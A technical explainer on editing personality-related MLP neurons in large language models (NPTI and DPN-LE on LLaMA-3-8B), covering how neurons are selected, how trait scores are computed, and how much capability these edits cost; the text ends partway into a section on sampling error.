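# Editing personality neurons in large language models, and what it costs in capability

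## Neurons, personality scores and what an edit changes

Neuron-based personality editing changes the personality that a large language model shows in its writing. A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers give the model opposite personality instructions, look for neurons (the network's individual units) whose values differ between the two, and change those values while the model runs.

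Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, edited personality neurons with NPTI, a method that changes tens of thousands of neurons for each trait. They measured mostly small losses in the model's general ability. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, measured much larger losses with NPTI and proposed Dual Personality Neuron Localization and Editing (DPN-LE), which changes about 1,400 neurons instead. A question underlying this disagreement is whether the edited neurons are specific to personality, since a neuron can respond to a personality instruction without having much to do with personality in particular.

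Both groups experimented mainly on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). It is the example throughout this section.

### The Big Five, and what a model's personality is

Psychologists commonly describe personality with the Big Five traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model is based on how people's answers to questionnaire items vary together in clusters. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) recounts that the same five factors kept emerging over decades of research. Each trait is a scale with two ends, which the editing papers treat as two directions in which to push a language model. The table condenses Zheng and colleagues' descriptions.

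| Trait | High direction (+) | Low direction (-) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious, imaginative, drawn to art and novelty | practical, conventional, fond of routine |
| Conscientiousness | organized, disciplined, plans ahead | spontaneous, casual about obligations |
| Extraversion | outgoing, talkative, seeks stimulation | reserved, quiet, prefers solitude |
| Agreeableness | trusting, helpful, considerate | competitive, skeptical, puts own interests first |
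| Neuroticism | anxious, moody, reacts strongly to stress | calm, resilient, even-tempered |

"High" does not always mean attractive: a model pushed high on neuroticism writes like a worried person.

In this report, a language model's "personality" means a pattern in the text it produces. An extraverted model gives answers that read as if an outgoing person had written them. The methods do not require the model to have an inner self, and the experiments could not detect one.

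People want to control this pattern for practical reasons. Deng and colleagues mention role-play, games and therapeutic settings. *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds personalized assistants and simulated users, and Zheng and colleagues add social surveys, where a model stands in for human respondents. Most of these uses need the model to stay capable as well as in character. A model edited to be introverted is a poor survey respondent if it can no longer follow the questions, so an edit's effect on capability matters as much as how strongly it changes personality.

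### One layer, and one neuron in it

LLaMA-3-8B is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and consists of a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by an MLP block, which processes each token separately and contains the neurons. The MLP block is also called the feed-forward network, or FFN.

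Most recent models use a gated MLP block, a form that *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed. In the notation of Deng and colleagues, slightly simplified, it computes

h = (act(xW₁) ⊙ xW₃) W₂

Here x is the vector that enters the block, a list of 4,096 numbers in LLaMA-3-8B. The block multiplies x by two learned matrices, W₁ and W₃, to get two lists of 14,336 numbers each. The function act leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. The symbol ⊙ means that the two lists are multiplied position by position, so the first list works as a set of gates on the second. W₂ turns the 14,336 products back into 4,096 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Programmers call W₁, W₃ and W₂ the gate, up and down projections, as does *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024).

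A neuron is one of the 14,336 positions in the middle of this computation. Write aᵢ for the product at position i, and wᵢ for the i-th row of W₂. The formula then becomes a plain sum:

h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₁₄₃₃₆w₁₄₃₃₆

Each neuron therefore contributes one fixed direction, wᵢ, scaled by its activation, aᵢ, which changes from token to token. Raising aᵢ by some amount moves the residual stream along wᵢ by the same amount, whatever the text is about, and all later layers receive the result.

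The two methods define a neuron's value slightly differently. Deng and colleagues use the gate alone, act(xW₁) at position i, and count the neuron as active when that value is above zero. Zheng and colleagues use the full product aᵢ, which they record just before the down projection. Adding a constant to aᵢ always moves the output in the same direction along wᵢ. If an editor adds the constant to the gate instead, the block still multiplies it by the matching entry of xW₃, which varies by token and can be negative, so the same edit can move the output in opposite directions at two tokens in the same sentence.

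*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the 8B model 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, which makes

32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons.

Any count of edited neurons should be compared with this total. The three matrices around the neurons hold about 5.6 billion of the model's roughly 8 billion parameters, so an edit to MLP neurons acts on the largest part of the network. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the second model in the DPN-LE experiments, has 28 layers of 18,944 neurons, or 530,432 in total. By the same definition, the 123-billion-parameter Mistral-Large has about 2.5 million neurons, based on the architecture listed in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026).

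The idea that one such unit might have a recognizable function goes back at least to 2017. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained an LSTM, an older kind of language network, and found in it a "sentiment neuron" whose value was positive or negative according to the sentiment of the text. Deng and colleagues compare one of their agreeableness neurons to it. In 2021 Dai and colleagues described "knowledge neurons", which Zheng and colleagues summarize as MLP neurons to which a gradient-based method traces particular pieces of factual knowledge. Personality editing applies the same idea to character, but NPTI selects tens of thousands of neurons per trait, whereas Radford's group identified a single unit. In a set that large, many neurons are likely to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

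### Four places to intervene

The easiest way to give a model a personality is prompting, which changes only the input text. Deng and colleagues compare their method with two kinds of prompt. One uses a single adjective ("you are an extraverted person"), and the other, called P², uses a longer character description written by ChatGPT. The NPTI and DPN-LE papers both begin with the criticism that the results depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

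Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples. Deng and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added matrices and leaves the original ones unchanged. They treat the result as the upper limit for their own method.

A third option is to edit stored weights directly, without a conventional training run. ROME and MEMIT, two methods by Meng and colleagues, locate factual associations in MLP layers and rewrite them. The change persists because every later conversation runs on the altered weights.

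NPTI and DPN-LE belong to a fourth kind, which leaves the weights as they are and uses added code to change the activations each time the model runs. Switching the code off restores the original model. Zheng and colleagues call both ROME and NPTI "neuron-editing methods", which is a fair description of where the edits happen but obscures the fact that only ROME changes the weights. Other methods of the fourth kind act elsewhere in the layer. ActAdd adds a vector to the residual stream, and PAS shifts the output of selected attention heads.

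Changing activations still requires finding the right neurons first. On one A800 graphics card, Deng and colleagues measured 0.11 seconds per question for NPTI's search and 0.26 seconds for fine-tuning. For the 36,000 questions on a trait, the search therefore takes a little over an hour and fine-tuning takes more than two and a half hours. Generating answers took 0.09 seconds per question with the edit and 0.08 with the fine-tuned model, so the edit adds very little time.

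### PersonalityBench

Deng and colleagues built a dataset called PersonalityBench to find the neurons and test the result, and later methods reuse it. Each item pairs a personality description with a situational question. To produce the descriptions, they had ChatGPT turn the facets of each trait (extraversion, for example, covers friendliness, assertiveness and cheerfulness) into short texts in the second person. They corrected the first batch by hand and used it as a model for the rest. According to Zheng and colleagues, there are 80 descriptions for each direction of each trait.

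The questions are based on behaviors in the IPIP-NEO-300, a public personality questionnaire with 300 items. ChatGPT combined these behaviors with everyday topics such as technology or the arts, wrote a scenario containing a dilemma, and then revised it to remove leading language. In the conference version of their paper, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2025) give the example of choosing between a group fitness class and exercising at home. The model's answer is enthusiastic about the group class when it is given an extraverted description, but with an introverted description it answers that it would rather exercise alone, on its own terms, without worrying about other people's opinions.

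The search for neurons uses 180,000 such questions, an average of 36,000 per trait. For the separate test set, the team derived about 90 questions per trait from SocialIQA, an existing set of questions about social situations. Five Chinese undergraduates checked a sample of 400 questions and 50 descriptions. For every trait, at least three of the five accepted 90% or more of the questions as able to separate people at opposite ends of the trait. That is reassuring about the questions, but five students from one country are a weak basis for judging what reveals personality in general.

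When Deng and colleagues use no personality prompt, they still tell the model to imagine that it is "a real person rather than a language model". The scores therefore describe a character the model is playing, even before any edit, and an edit changes that character.

### How a judge model turns answers into scores

A second language model, GPT-4o, grades the answers. For each one, it writes an explanation of at most 30 words, then scores from 1 to 5 how strongly the answer shows the trait. Under a separate prompt, it also grades fluency from 1 to 5, ignoring length and informal language.

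The papers then combine the two directions into a single number per trait. Let H be the mean trait score when the method pushes the model high, and L the mean trait score when it pushes the model low. A successful low push makes L small, so the scorer reverses it to 6 − L, a step that Wei and colleagues spell out. The trait total T is

T = H + (6 − L) = 6 + (H − L)

With no edit, H and L come from the same model answering the same questions, so both equal some score s. The total, H + (6 − L), is then s + (6 − s) = 6, so a model that is warm by default and one that is cold by default both get 6 on agreeableness. Zheng and colleagues confirm this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gets between 5.96 and 6.04 on the five traits when the edit strength is zero. The maximum is 10, when H is 5 and L is 1, and a method that reversed those two scores would get 2.

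The useful range therefore runs from 6 to 10, and a total that looks respectable out of 10 can reflect only a small effect. In Deng and colleagues' results for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, PAS averages 6.93, which covers 23% of the distance from 6 to 10. NPTI's 9.43 covers 86%.

A trait total also doesn't show how much each direction of editing contributed. Suppose an unedited model scores 4.2 on agreeableness, and edits raise it to 4.9 in one direction and lower it to 1.3 in the other. The total is 9.6, but 2.9 of the 3.6 points gained come from making the model disagreeable. H and L are needed separately to tell whether a method can make an agreeable model more agreeable, but the main results tables in both papers print only the total.

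The fluency total is the sum of the two fluency scores, with neither reversed. Its maximum is also 10, but a fluency total of 6 has no special meaning. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct already gets 9.94 with a one-adjective prompt, so in practice the total measures how much fluency a method removes.

GPT-4o's scores seem good enough to separate strong methods from weak ones. Deng and colleagues had five people rank the answers of five methods to 200 questions, and both the human and GPT-4o rankings placed PAS last and the one-adjective prompt second to last. GPT-4o's ranking had fine-tuning first, while the human ranking had NPTI first with an average rank of 2.27, just ahead of P² at 2.32 and fine-tuning at 2.37. Any two of the people ordered a given pair of answers the same way in 65% to 87% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Small gaps between scores deserve less confidence, because even a plain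 prompt's results do not reproduce exactly. When Zheng and colleagues reran the one-adjective prompt on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, their totals were within 0.3 of the earlier ones for three traits, but were higher for neuroticism (8.04 versus 7.18) and openness (7.42 versus 6.31).

### Whether human traits carry over to models

Deng and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questionnaires because of a criticism made in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023). Models given a standard 50-item Big Five test tended to agree with opposite statements, claiming to be both introverted and extraverted. The study measured this as the gap between a model's scores on normally worded and reverse-worded items, after putting both on one scale. The average gap is close to zero among about a million human respondents, but it was 0.6 for GPT-4 (not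 statistically significant) and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The group then had models answer a second questionnaire under many different personas. Human answers to that questionnaire fall into five clean clusters, but the models' answers did not in any of the set-ups.

Some later findings look more favorable. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) posed the Big Five Inventory in 2,500 ways and found that the scores varied less than they do between people. But a model that agrees with everything would also be very consistent, so this stability does not answer Sühr and colleagues' criticism. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) instructed models to play high or low on each trait, and none of them answered the questionnaire consistently across all five. *ActTraitBench* (2026), in its review of this literature,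 also notes poor agreement between repeated tests of the same model, and *FATE-5* (2026) recommends using several instruments and question formats.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly whether the answers predict behavior. Eleven models filled in Big Five items and then, in the same conversation, did tasks that measured risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a behavior, 3 were statistically significant, and 2 of those ran opposite to what theory predicts. Questions about the specific behavior predicted it much better, with an average correlation of 0.40 excluding the implicit-bias task. The weak Big Five results are partly due to the traits themselves, since even in humans such broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behavior.

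PersonalityBench avoids some of these problems because a judge reads free text, so a habit of ticking "agree" cannot inflate the score. But its questions come from a human questionnaire and assume the five traits, although the clusters that justify five traits in people did not appear in the models that Sühr and colleagues tested. The model also only describes what an imagined person would feel or do. A trait total of 9.9 on neuroticism shows that an edit makes the model write like an anxious person when someone asks about feelings and choices. The total does not measure how the model would act in a task where nobody asks about them.

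## Finding and changing tens of thousands of neurons: NPTI

NPTI searches for neurons once for each trait. It then edits them while the model answers new questions without any personality description.

### Finding the neurons

For extraversion, the model answers about 36,000 PersonalityBench questions twice, once with a description of an outgoing person in the prompt and once with a description of a reserved person. The prompt format, which Zheng and colleagues later reused, tells the model to immerse itself fully in the persona. The model always chooses the most likely next token, with a small penalty for repetition, so random sampling adds no noise to the comparison.

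At every token the model generates, NPTI checks whether each neuron's gate value is above zero. A neuron's activation probability, Pr, is the share of tokens at which it is. Deng and colleagues then subtract one direction from the other:

δ = Pr(high) − Pr(low)

If a neuron is above zero at 62% of tokens in the extraverted answers and at 37% in the introverted ones, its δ is 0.25. Neurons with δ above 0.10 form the high set, and those with δ below −0.10 form the low set. NPTI does not change the rest.

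Neuron 12,975 in layer 15 belongs to the high set for agreeableness. Its values are mostly positive when the model plays an agreeable person, and mostly negative and closer to zero when the model plays a disagreeable one.

With this much text, chance is unlikely to produce a gap of 10 points. Even if each of the 36,000 answers counted as a single observation, the standard error of δ would be below 0.4 points. So the selected neurons behave differently in the two sets of answers, but the reason is less certain, because the answers differ in vocabulary and tone as well as in personality. A neuron that responds to casual, upbeat wording could pass the test for extraversion even if it responded just as strongly to similar wording in an advertisement. The selection rule therefore supports the label "personality-related", which Deng and colleagues use in most of their text, but not "extraversion-specific",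 which they use in a diagram in the conference paper.

The rule also measures how often a neuron is active, not how strongly. If a neuron is above zero at every token in both sets of answers but its values are twice as large in the extraverted ones, its δ is zero and NPTI misses it. NPTI would instead select a neuron that stays close to zero but is above it more often in one set of answers than in the other.

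### Changing them

To push the model toward the high end of a trait, NPTI replaces each neuron's value n with a new value n′:

- **High set:** n′ = n + γ · a₉₅ · f(δ)
- **Low set:** n′ = min(0, n)
- **All other neurons:** n′ = n

To push toward the low end, the two sets swap roles.

The size of the addition depends on three quantities. Deng and colleagues give the edit strength γ as 1.4. The value a₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's own activations without an edit, so a neuron that normally takes large values gets a large addition. The weight f depends on how clearly the search separated the two directions:

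f(δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(|δ| − 0.15)))

This is an S-shaped curve that passes through 0.5 when |δ| is 0.15. The table gives the weight and the resulting addition for a few cases.

| Size of δ | Weight f | Addition at γ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.53 × a₉₅ |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.70 × a₉₅ |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 1.02 × a₉₅ |
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.29 × a₉₅ |

Even a neuron that only just passes the threshold gets more than a third of the full addition.

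Take an invented extraversion neuron with the δ of 0.25 from above, and suppose its a₉₅ is 0.40. A push toward extraversion then gives

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × 0.10)) = 0.73

addition = 1.4 × 0.40 × 0.73 = 0.41

The formula adds 0.41 to the neuron's value at every token, whatever the text is about. A value of 0.10 becomes 0.51, and a value of −0.05 becomes 0.36, so the edit switches on a neuron that was off.

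NPTI edits the gate, so the effect on the residual stream still depends on the matching entry of xW₃. If that entry is 0.5 at the first token, the edit moves the residual stream by 0.20 along the neuron's direction wᵢ. If the entry is −0.3 at the second token, the edit moves the stream by 0.12 in the opposite direction. NPTI therefore makes a neuron pass on more of whatever the other half of the block computes, rather than send a fixed "be extraverted" signal.

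To push the model toward introversion, NPTI clips the same neuron at zero, so its value of 0.10 becomes 0 and its value of −0.05 does not change. The usual gate function, SiLU, never goes below about −0.28, so a clipped neuron contributes little. Deng and colleagues based this step on work by Tang and colleagues, who found in 2024 that switching off the neurons tied to one language weakened the model's output in that language and had little effect on others.

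a₉₅ sets the scale of the addition but doesn't cap the result. Deng and colleagues write that it keeps the change within each neuron's upper bounds, and *Personality Vector* (2025), which uses the same formula as a baseline on two other models, repeats the claim. But if the invented neuron is already at 0.40, the edit takes it to 0.81, about twice a value it normally exceeds at only 5% of tokens. Any neuron with a δ larger than about 0.24 gets an addition bigger than its own a₉₅.

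The strength of the clipping can't be adjusted, because neither γ nor f appears in that line of the formula. During a push toward extraversion, a neuron with a δ of −0.11 therefore loses all its positive activity, just as one with a δ of −0.50 does. Setting γ to zero would not restore the original model, because the clipping would continue.

### How many neurons an edit touches

Deng and colleagues put the number of neurons at around 20,000 in LLaMA-3-8B. Zheng and colleagues give separate counts for the high and low directions of each trait. These must be the sizes of the two sets of neurons, because pushing a trait high or low changes the same neurons overall, yet the counts differ. The last two columns show the combined size of the two sets and compare it with the model's 458,752 neurons.

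| Trait | High set | Low set | Both | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 28,193 | 31,790 | 59,983 | 13.1% |
| Conscientiousness | 10,278 | 16,997 | 27,275 | 5.9% |
| Extraversion | 27,427 | 24,519 | 51,946 | 11.3% |
| Agreeableness | 21,008 | 21,083 | 42,091 | 9.2% |
| Neuroticism | 19,211 | 16,313 | 35,524 | 7.7% |
| Average | 21,223 | 22,140 | 43,364 | 9.5% |

Each NPTI edit acts on both sets of neurons, about 43,000 in total. The usual figure of about 20,000 covers only one set. Somewhat fewer than 43,000 neurons change at any one token, because clipping does nothing to a neuron whose activation is already at or below zero.

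The five totals add up to 216,819, or 47% of all the neurons in the model. If no neuron belonged to more than one trait, almost half of the MLP neurons would be personality neurons, which is hard to believe because the model also has to do tasks like arithmetic and French translation. If many neurons belong to several traits, they are not specific to any one of them. We can't tell from the counts alone how much the traits overlap, but neither possibility fits the idea that each trait has its own dedicated neurons.

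The selected neurons are mostly in the late layers. Deng and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that the last few MLP blocks matter most for conceptual knowledge. But when they edited one layer at a time, and then five consecutive layers at a time, for agreeableness and neuroticism, the middle layers influenced the trait score most and the late layers least. No group of five worked as well as editing every layer, so NPTI edits them all.

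Two effects could each explain why editing does not work best in the layers with the most selected neurons. Many late neurons may only help produce the wording of a reply whose tone earlier layers have already determined. If that tone is anxious, these neurons will show a large δ without having caused the anxiety. Also, an edit to a middle layer can affect every layer after it, while a late edit has few layers left to affect.

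### How well it changes personality

On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, NPTI's average trait total of 9.43 is the same as that of P², the longer character description. Fine-tuning gets 9.61, or 90% of the distance from 6 to 10. Deng and colleagues report these totals by trait:

| Trait | NPTI | One adjective | P² | ActAdd | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 8.50 | 6.31 | 9.21 | 8.52 | 9.66 |
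| Conscientiousness | 9.25 | 9.24 | 9.24 | 6.61 | 9.23 |
| Extraversion | 9.86 | 9.50 | 9.46 | 8.84 | 9.86 |
| Agreeableness | 9.64 | 9.72 | 9.68 | 8.20 | 9.87 |
| Neuroticism | 9.92 | 7.18 | 9.54 | 8.90 | 9.42 |
| Average | 9.43 | 8.39 | 9.43 | 8.20 | 9.61 |

NPTI ties with P² overall because large differences on individual traits cancel out. NPTI is ahead on neuroticism and extraversion but well behind on openness, where it covers only 63% of the available range. It also beats fine-tuning on neuroticism, so fine-tuning is not really the upper limit that Deng and colleagues call it. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, the one-adjective prompt does about as well as NPTI and requires no search or access to the model's neurons.

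Editing more neurons does not go with a stronger result. Openness has the most neurons of any trait and the lowest total, while neuroticism has the second fewest and the highest total.

NPTI's answers are also more consistent than prompted ones. The summed variance of the trait scores in the two directions averages 0.49 for both NPTI and fine-tuning, 0.83 for P², and 0.96 for the one-adjective prompt. Part of the difference could be a ceiling effect, since scores that are nearly all 5 have little room to vary. But NPTI's advantage in stability looks real, because on conscientiousness, where NPTI and P² have almost identical totals, the variance is 0.66 for NPTI and 1.18 for P².

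The human ranking, which did not include ActAdd, shows a similar pattern. NPTI's narrow overall lead comes mainly from neuroticism, where its average rank was 1.85 and the next best, P², had 2.28. It also led on extraversion, with 2.09 against 2.21 for fine-tuning. On openness, NPTI's 2.48 was worse than fine-tuning's 2.12 and P²'s 2.13. The five methods' average ranks add up to only 13.15, whereas untied ranks would add up to 15, so the judges must often have given ties, apparently because many of the answers were hard to tell apart.

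An earlier version of the paper included a test that the conference version leaves out. Deng and colleagues tried to make the model imitate 300 real people who had filled in the IPIP-NEO-300 questionnaire. They used each person's scores on a 120-item short form to guide the neuron edits, then had the edited model answer the full 300 items. On the scale from 1 to 5, its answers differed from the person's by an average of 0.70 points across the five traits, compared with 0.88 for PAS and 1.19 for a prompt with examples. This suggests that NPTI can set intermediate levels of a trait as well as extremes, but the short form and the full questionnaire are so closely related that the test provides little evidence about anything beyond the questionnaire. The test also relies on the multiple-choice format that the same paper criticizes.

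### Other models and mixed personalities

Deng and colleagues repeated the automatic evaluation on three more models, adjusting only the setting γ for each. The table shows the average of each model's five trait totals.

| Model | NPTI | One adjective | P² | Traits on which NPTI beats both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.47 | 8.55 | 8.27 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 9.15 | 7.91 | 8.86 | 2 of 5 |
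| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 8.22 | 7.98 | 7.41 | 3 of 5 |

NPTI has the highest average on every model, so its success isn't limited to LLaMA, but its strength varies a good deal. On Mistral it gets 7.43 for agreeableness, a little over a third of the available range, while the one-adjective prompt gets 8.46. The prompts' results also vary by model, with the detailed P² description doing worse than a single adjective on Mistral and better on Gemma. The paper gives no fluency scores for the three additional models, so readers can't tell how the stronger results affected readability.

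NPTI can also combine two traits by editing the neurons for both at once. Deng and colleagues give examples for six pairs of traits, without scoring them. In one, the model is asked about a new adventure activity that clashes with a family trip. After being edited to be open and unconscientious, it cancels the trip. When it is only prompted to have those traits, it keeps the family plans, which fits them less well.

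Another example, which combines extraversion and neuroticism in answering whether to approach an influential stranger at a party, is less convincing. Deng and colleagues contend that the prompted answer mostly shows extraversion and ignores neuroticism, but that answer mentions hyperventilating and having to muster the courage to speak. The edited answer is calmer in style and describes worries more fully. A few chosen examples cannot show that editing mixes traits better than prompting, especially since nobody scored them.

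### The trade-off in the ablations

Deng and colleagues ran an ablation on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, varying three parts of the method to see how each affected trait scores and fluency.

Raising γ makes the trait stronger and the writing less fluent. Deng and colleagues found this in both directions for agreeableness, and found consistent trends for the other traits. Lowering the selection threshold adds neurons to the two sets, so the trait score gradually rises and fluency falls. They chose a threshold of 10 percentage points because fluency levels off there while the trait score is still fairly high. They tested up to 70,000 to 100,000 neurons, depending on the trait, and 100,000 is more than a fifth of the model's neurons.

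Deng and colleagues also used fluency to choose γ. Of the values they tried, they took the one with the highest trait score whose fluency matched that of prompted answers when rounded to one decimal place. NPTI's average fluency total is 9.86, compared with 9.94 for the one-adjective prompt and 8.87 for ActAdd. NPTI comes close to prompting partly because γ was tuned this way. The result shows that NPTI can be both strong and fluent at some settings, and the ablations show that fluency falls beyond them.

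It is not entirely clear which γ produced the published results. The text gives a single value of 1.4, but the plots Deng and colleagues used to choose γ run from 0.9 to 1.5 for agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion, from 0.7 to 1.5 for neuroticism, and only from 0.4 to 0.9 for openness. Since each plot marks the final choice, the openness edit probably used a γ of 0.9 or less. That would help explain its low trait total. It would also mean that Zheng and colleagues, who applied 1.4 to openness when they measured NPTI's effect on general ability, used a considerably stronger edit than the one that produced the 8.50.

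The ablation most relevant to specificity removes the weight f, so every neuron in the wanted set gets the full addition of γ · a₉₅. This changes little for a neuron with a δ of 0.40, whose weight was already 0.92, but it makes the addition more than two and a half times as large for a neuron with a δ of 0.10, whose weight was 0.38. Most of the increase therefore goes to the neurons that the search selected least clearly. Trait scores barely changed, while fluency fell considerably for most traits.

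Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that neurons with a smaller δ "might be less related" to the trait but matter a great deal for other things, such as fluency. NPTI still selects and edits these neurons. This suggests that a stricter selection could keep most of the personality change and do less damage, an idea DPN-LE later pursued.

However, fluency may have fallen simply because the edit became too strong. Removing f increases the total amount added to the network, and the γ ablation shows that a larger addition lowers fluency anyway. Trait scores had little room to rise in response, since they were already close to their maximum for most traits. The same result could therefore appear even if weakly and strongly selected neurons were equally involved in fluency. An experimenter could test this by removing f and lowering γ until the total addition matched the original edit. If fluency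 still fell, the likely cause would be which neurons received the addition. If it recovered, the size of the addition would be enough to explain the loss.

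## How the loss of ability is measured, and why two measurements disagree

The loss of ability from a personality edit is the model's score on a task unrelated to personality before the edit, minus its score on the same task after. If a model solves 75% of a set of math problems before an edit and 60% afterward, it has lost 15 percentage points, or a fifth of its original score. The difference measures the effect of the edit only if both tests use the same questions, prompt wording, worked examples (if any), answer length limit, and grading program.

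A measured loss of ability also applies only to one edit at one strength. A larger γ lowers fluency and probably reduces ability more, so a capability score measured at one setting is weak evidence about an edit whose trait score was measured at another.

Two groups measured the capability of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct after NPTI edits, and their results differ widely. Deng and colleagues found that no edit lowered the score on school-level math by more than 4.1 points. When Zheng and colleagues applied NPTI to the same model with γ set to 1.4, one edit lowered the math score from 75% to 9%.

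### The tests and their scoring

The two groups used five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) between them, but had only GSM8K in common.

| Benchmark | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school-level math word problems that take several steps | share of correct final answers |
| IFEval | instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length | share of instructions followed |
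| CommonsenseQA | multiple-choice questions about everyday life | share of correct choices |
| HotpotQA | questions that need facts from more than one source | exact match and F1 |
| TriviaQA | factual trivia questions | exact match and F1 |

IFEval has a strict score, which checks the reply exactly as written, and a loose score, which allows small extras such as an introductory line.

Exact match gives credit only if the model's answer is the same string as the reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared tokens:

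F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of tokens in the model's answer that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of tokens in the reference that also appear in the answer. Suppose the reference is "Jane Austen" and the model writes "It was Jane Austen". Counting words as tokens, precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/2, so F1 is 0.67. The exact-match score is zero, although the answer is right.

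An answer that matches exactly has an F1 of 1, so the average F1 on a benchmark can't be lower than the average exact match. Yet the unedited model in Zheng and colleagues' experiment has an exact match of 66.4 on TriviaQA and an F1 of 60.60. At least one of these scores must have been calculated differently from how the paper describes. The scoring program may, for example, count a match whenever the reference answer appears anywhere in the reply. A before-and-after comparison can still be valid if the same program scored both runs, but the discrepancy makes the paper's description of the scoring less reliable.

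### The two sets of results

Deng and colleagues report the following changes, in points, for NPTI. Each cell lists the change for the high direction first and the low direction second.

| Trait | GSM8K | IFEval, loose | IFEval, strict | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited score | 77.9 | 81.5 | 75.8 | 76.5 |
| Openness | −0.8 / −4.1 | −1.0 / −1.4 | −2.2 / +0.1 | −0.2 / −1.2 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.3 / −1.9 | +0.4 / −0.9 | +0.4 / −0.6 | +0.6 / −1.1 |
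| Extraversion | −1.2 / −3.4 | −5.4 / −0.2 | −5.2 / −2.2 | −0.8 / −1.4 |
| Agreeableness | −1.1 / −3.2 | −3.4 / −2.5 | −3.7 / −4.7 | −0.5 / −2.5 |
| Neuroticism | −2.4 / −0.5 | −3.7 / −1.3 | −4.7 / −2.6 | −7.0 / −0.7 |
| Average | −1.0 / −2.6 | −2.6 / −1.3 | −3.1 / −2.0 | −1.6 / −1.4 |

The paper reports that "most of the results decline slightly", and its table supports this. The edit for high conscientiousness raises all four scores by a fraction of a point, while the edit for high neuroticism lowers the CommonsenseQA score by 7.0 points, the largest loss in the table. The paper attributes both results to the character the model is playing, since a conscientious character explains its answers more carefully and a neurotic one doubts itself. Instruction following declines more than math on average, with a mean loss of 2.5 points on the strict score.

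Zheng and colleagues found these changes with the same method:

| Trait | GSM8K | TriviaQA exact match | TriviaQA F1 | HotpotQA exact match | HotpotQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited score | 75.36 | 66.4 | 60.60 | 13.0 | 25.24 |
| Openness | −17.59 / −66.03 | −6.6 / −11.5 | −4.83 / −6.85 | +1.0 / −1.9 | −0.78 / −3.65 |
| Conscientiousness | −5.16 / −29.34 | −1.8 / −4.3 | −1.35 / −2.82 | +3.1 / +1.7 | +1.45 / −0.08 |
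| Extraversion | −14.56 / −60.27 | −8.0 / −7.0 | −5.50 / −5.10 | +3.9 / −2.3 | +0.73 / −4.70 |
| Agreeableness | −15.09 / −33.21 | −5.4 / −5.7 | −4.15 / −2.91 | −4.0 / −0.6 | −3.82 / −1.84 |
| Neuroticism | −27.60 / −15.09 | −3.8 / −3.8 | −2.25 / −4.00 | −1.6 / −4.2 | −2.78 / −3.78 |
| Average | −16.00 / −40.79 | −5.12 / −6.46 | −3.61 / −4.34 | +0.48 / −1.46 | −1.04 / −2.81 |

The paper prints these losses with percent signs, but they are percentage points. Editing the model for low openness lowers its GSM8K accuracy by 88% relative to the original score, to 9.33%, or about 123 correct answers to the 1,319 questions. The corresponding score in the earlier experiment is 73.8%, which would be about 973 correct answers on the same test.

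Pushing a trait low reduces math ability far more on average than pushing it high. Zheng and colleagues suggest that pushing a trait low forces the model to inhibit its usual way of expressing itself, whereas pushing it high amplifies what is already there. Neuroticism is an exception, since pushing it high reduces math ability more. That makes sense if the loss depends on how far the edit takes the model from its default character, which is calm, open and agreeable. The inhibition explanation is weaker, because NPTI's formula treats the two directions symmetrically.

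Scores on HotpotQA and TriviaQA changed far less. The HotpotQA score could not fall far, since the unedited model gets only 13.0 on exact match. The average loss in the low direction is about 11% of the starting score on HotpotQA and 10% on TriviaQA by exact match, compared with 54% on GSM8K.

One reason for the difference may be that math problems take several steps to solve. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right 94.5% of the time, it solves 75% of problems. If the edit lowers the accuracy of each step to 81%, the model solves only 35%, close to the average that Zheng and colleagues found for the low direction. Recalling a novelist's name takes fewer steps, so the edit has fewer chances to cause an error.

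The HotpotQA scores also seem to depend on how the model phrases its answers. Editing for high extraversion raises exact match from 13.0 to 16.9, which is 39 more matches in 1,000 questions, while F1 rises by only 0.73. The edit probably changed the form of the replies so that more of them matched the reference string, since it is unlikely to have made the model almost a third better at combining facts.

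### How much of this is sampling error

Any score on a limited number of questions has some sampling error. For n questions and a success rate p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

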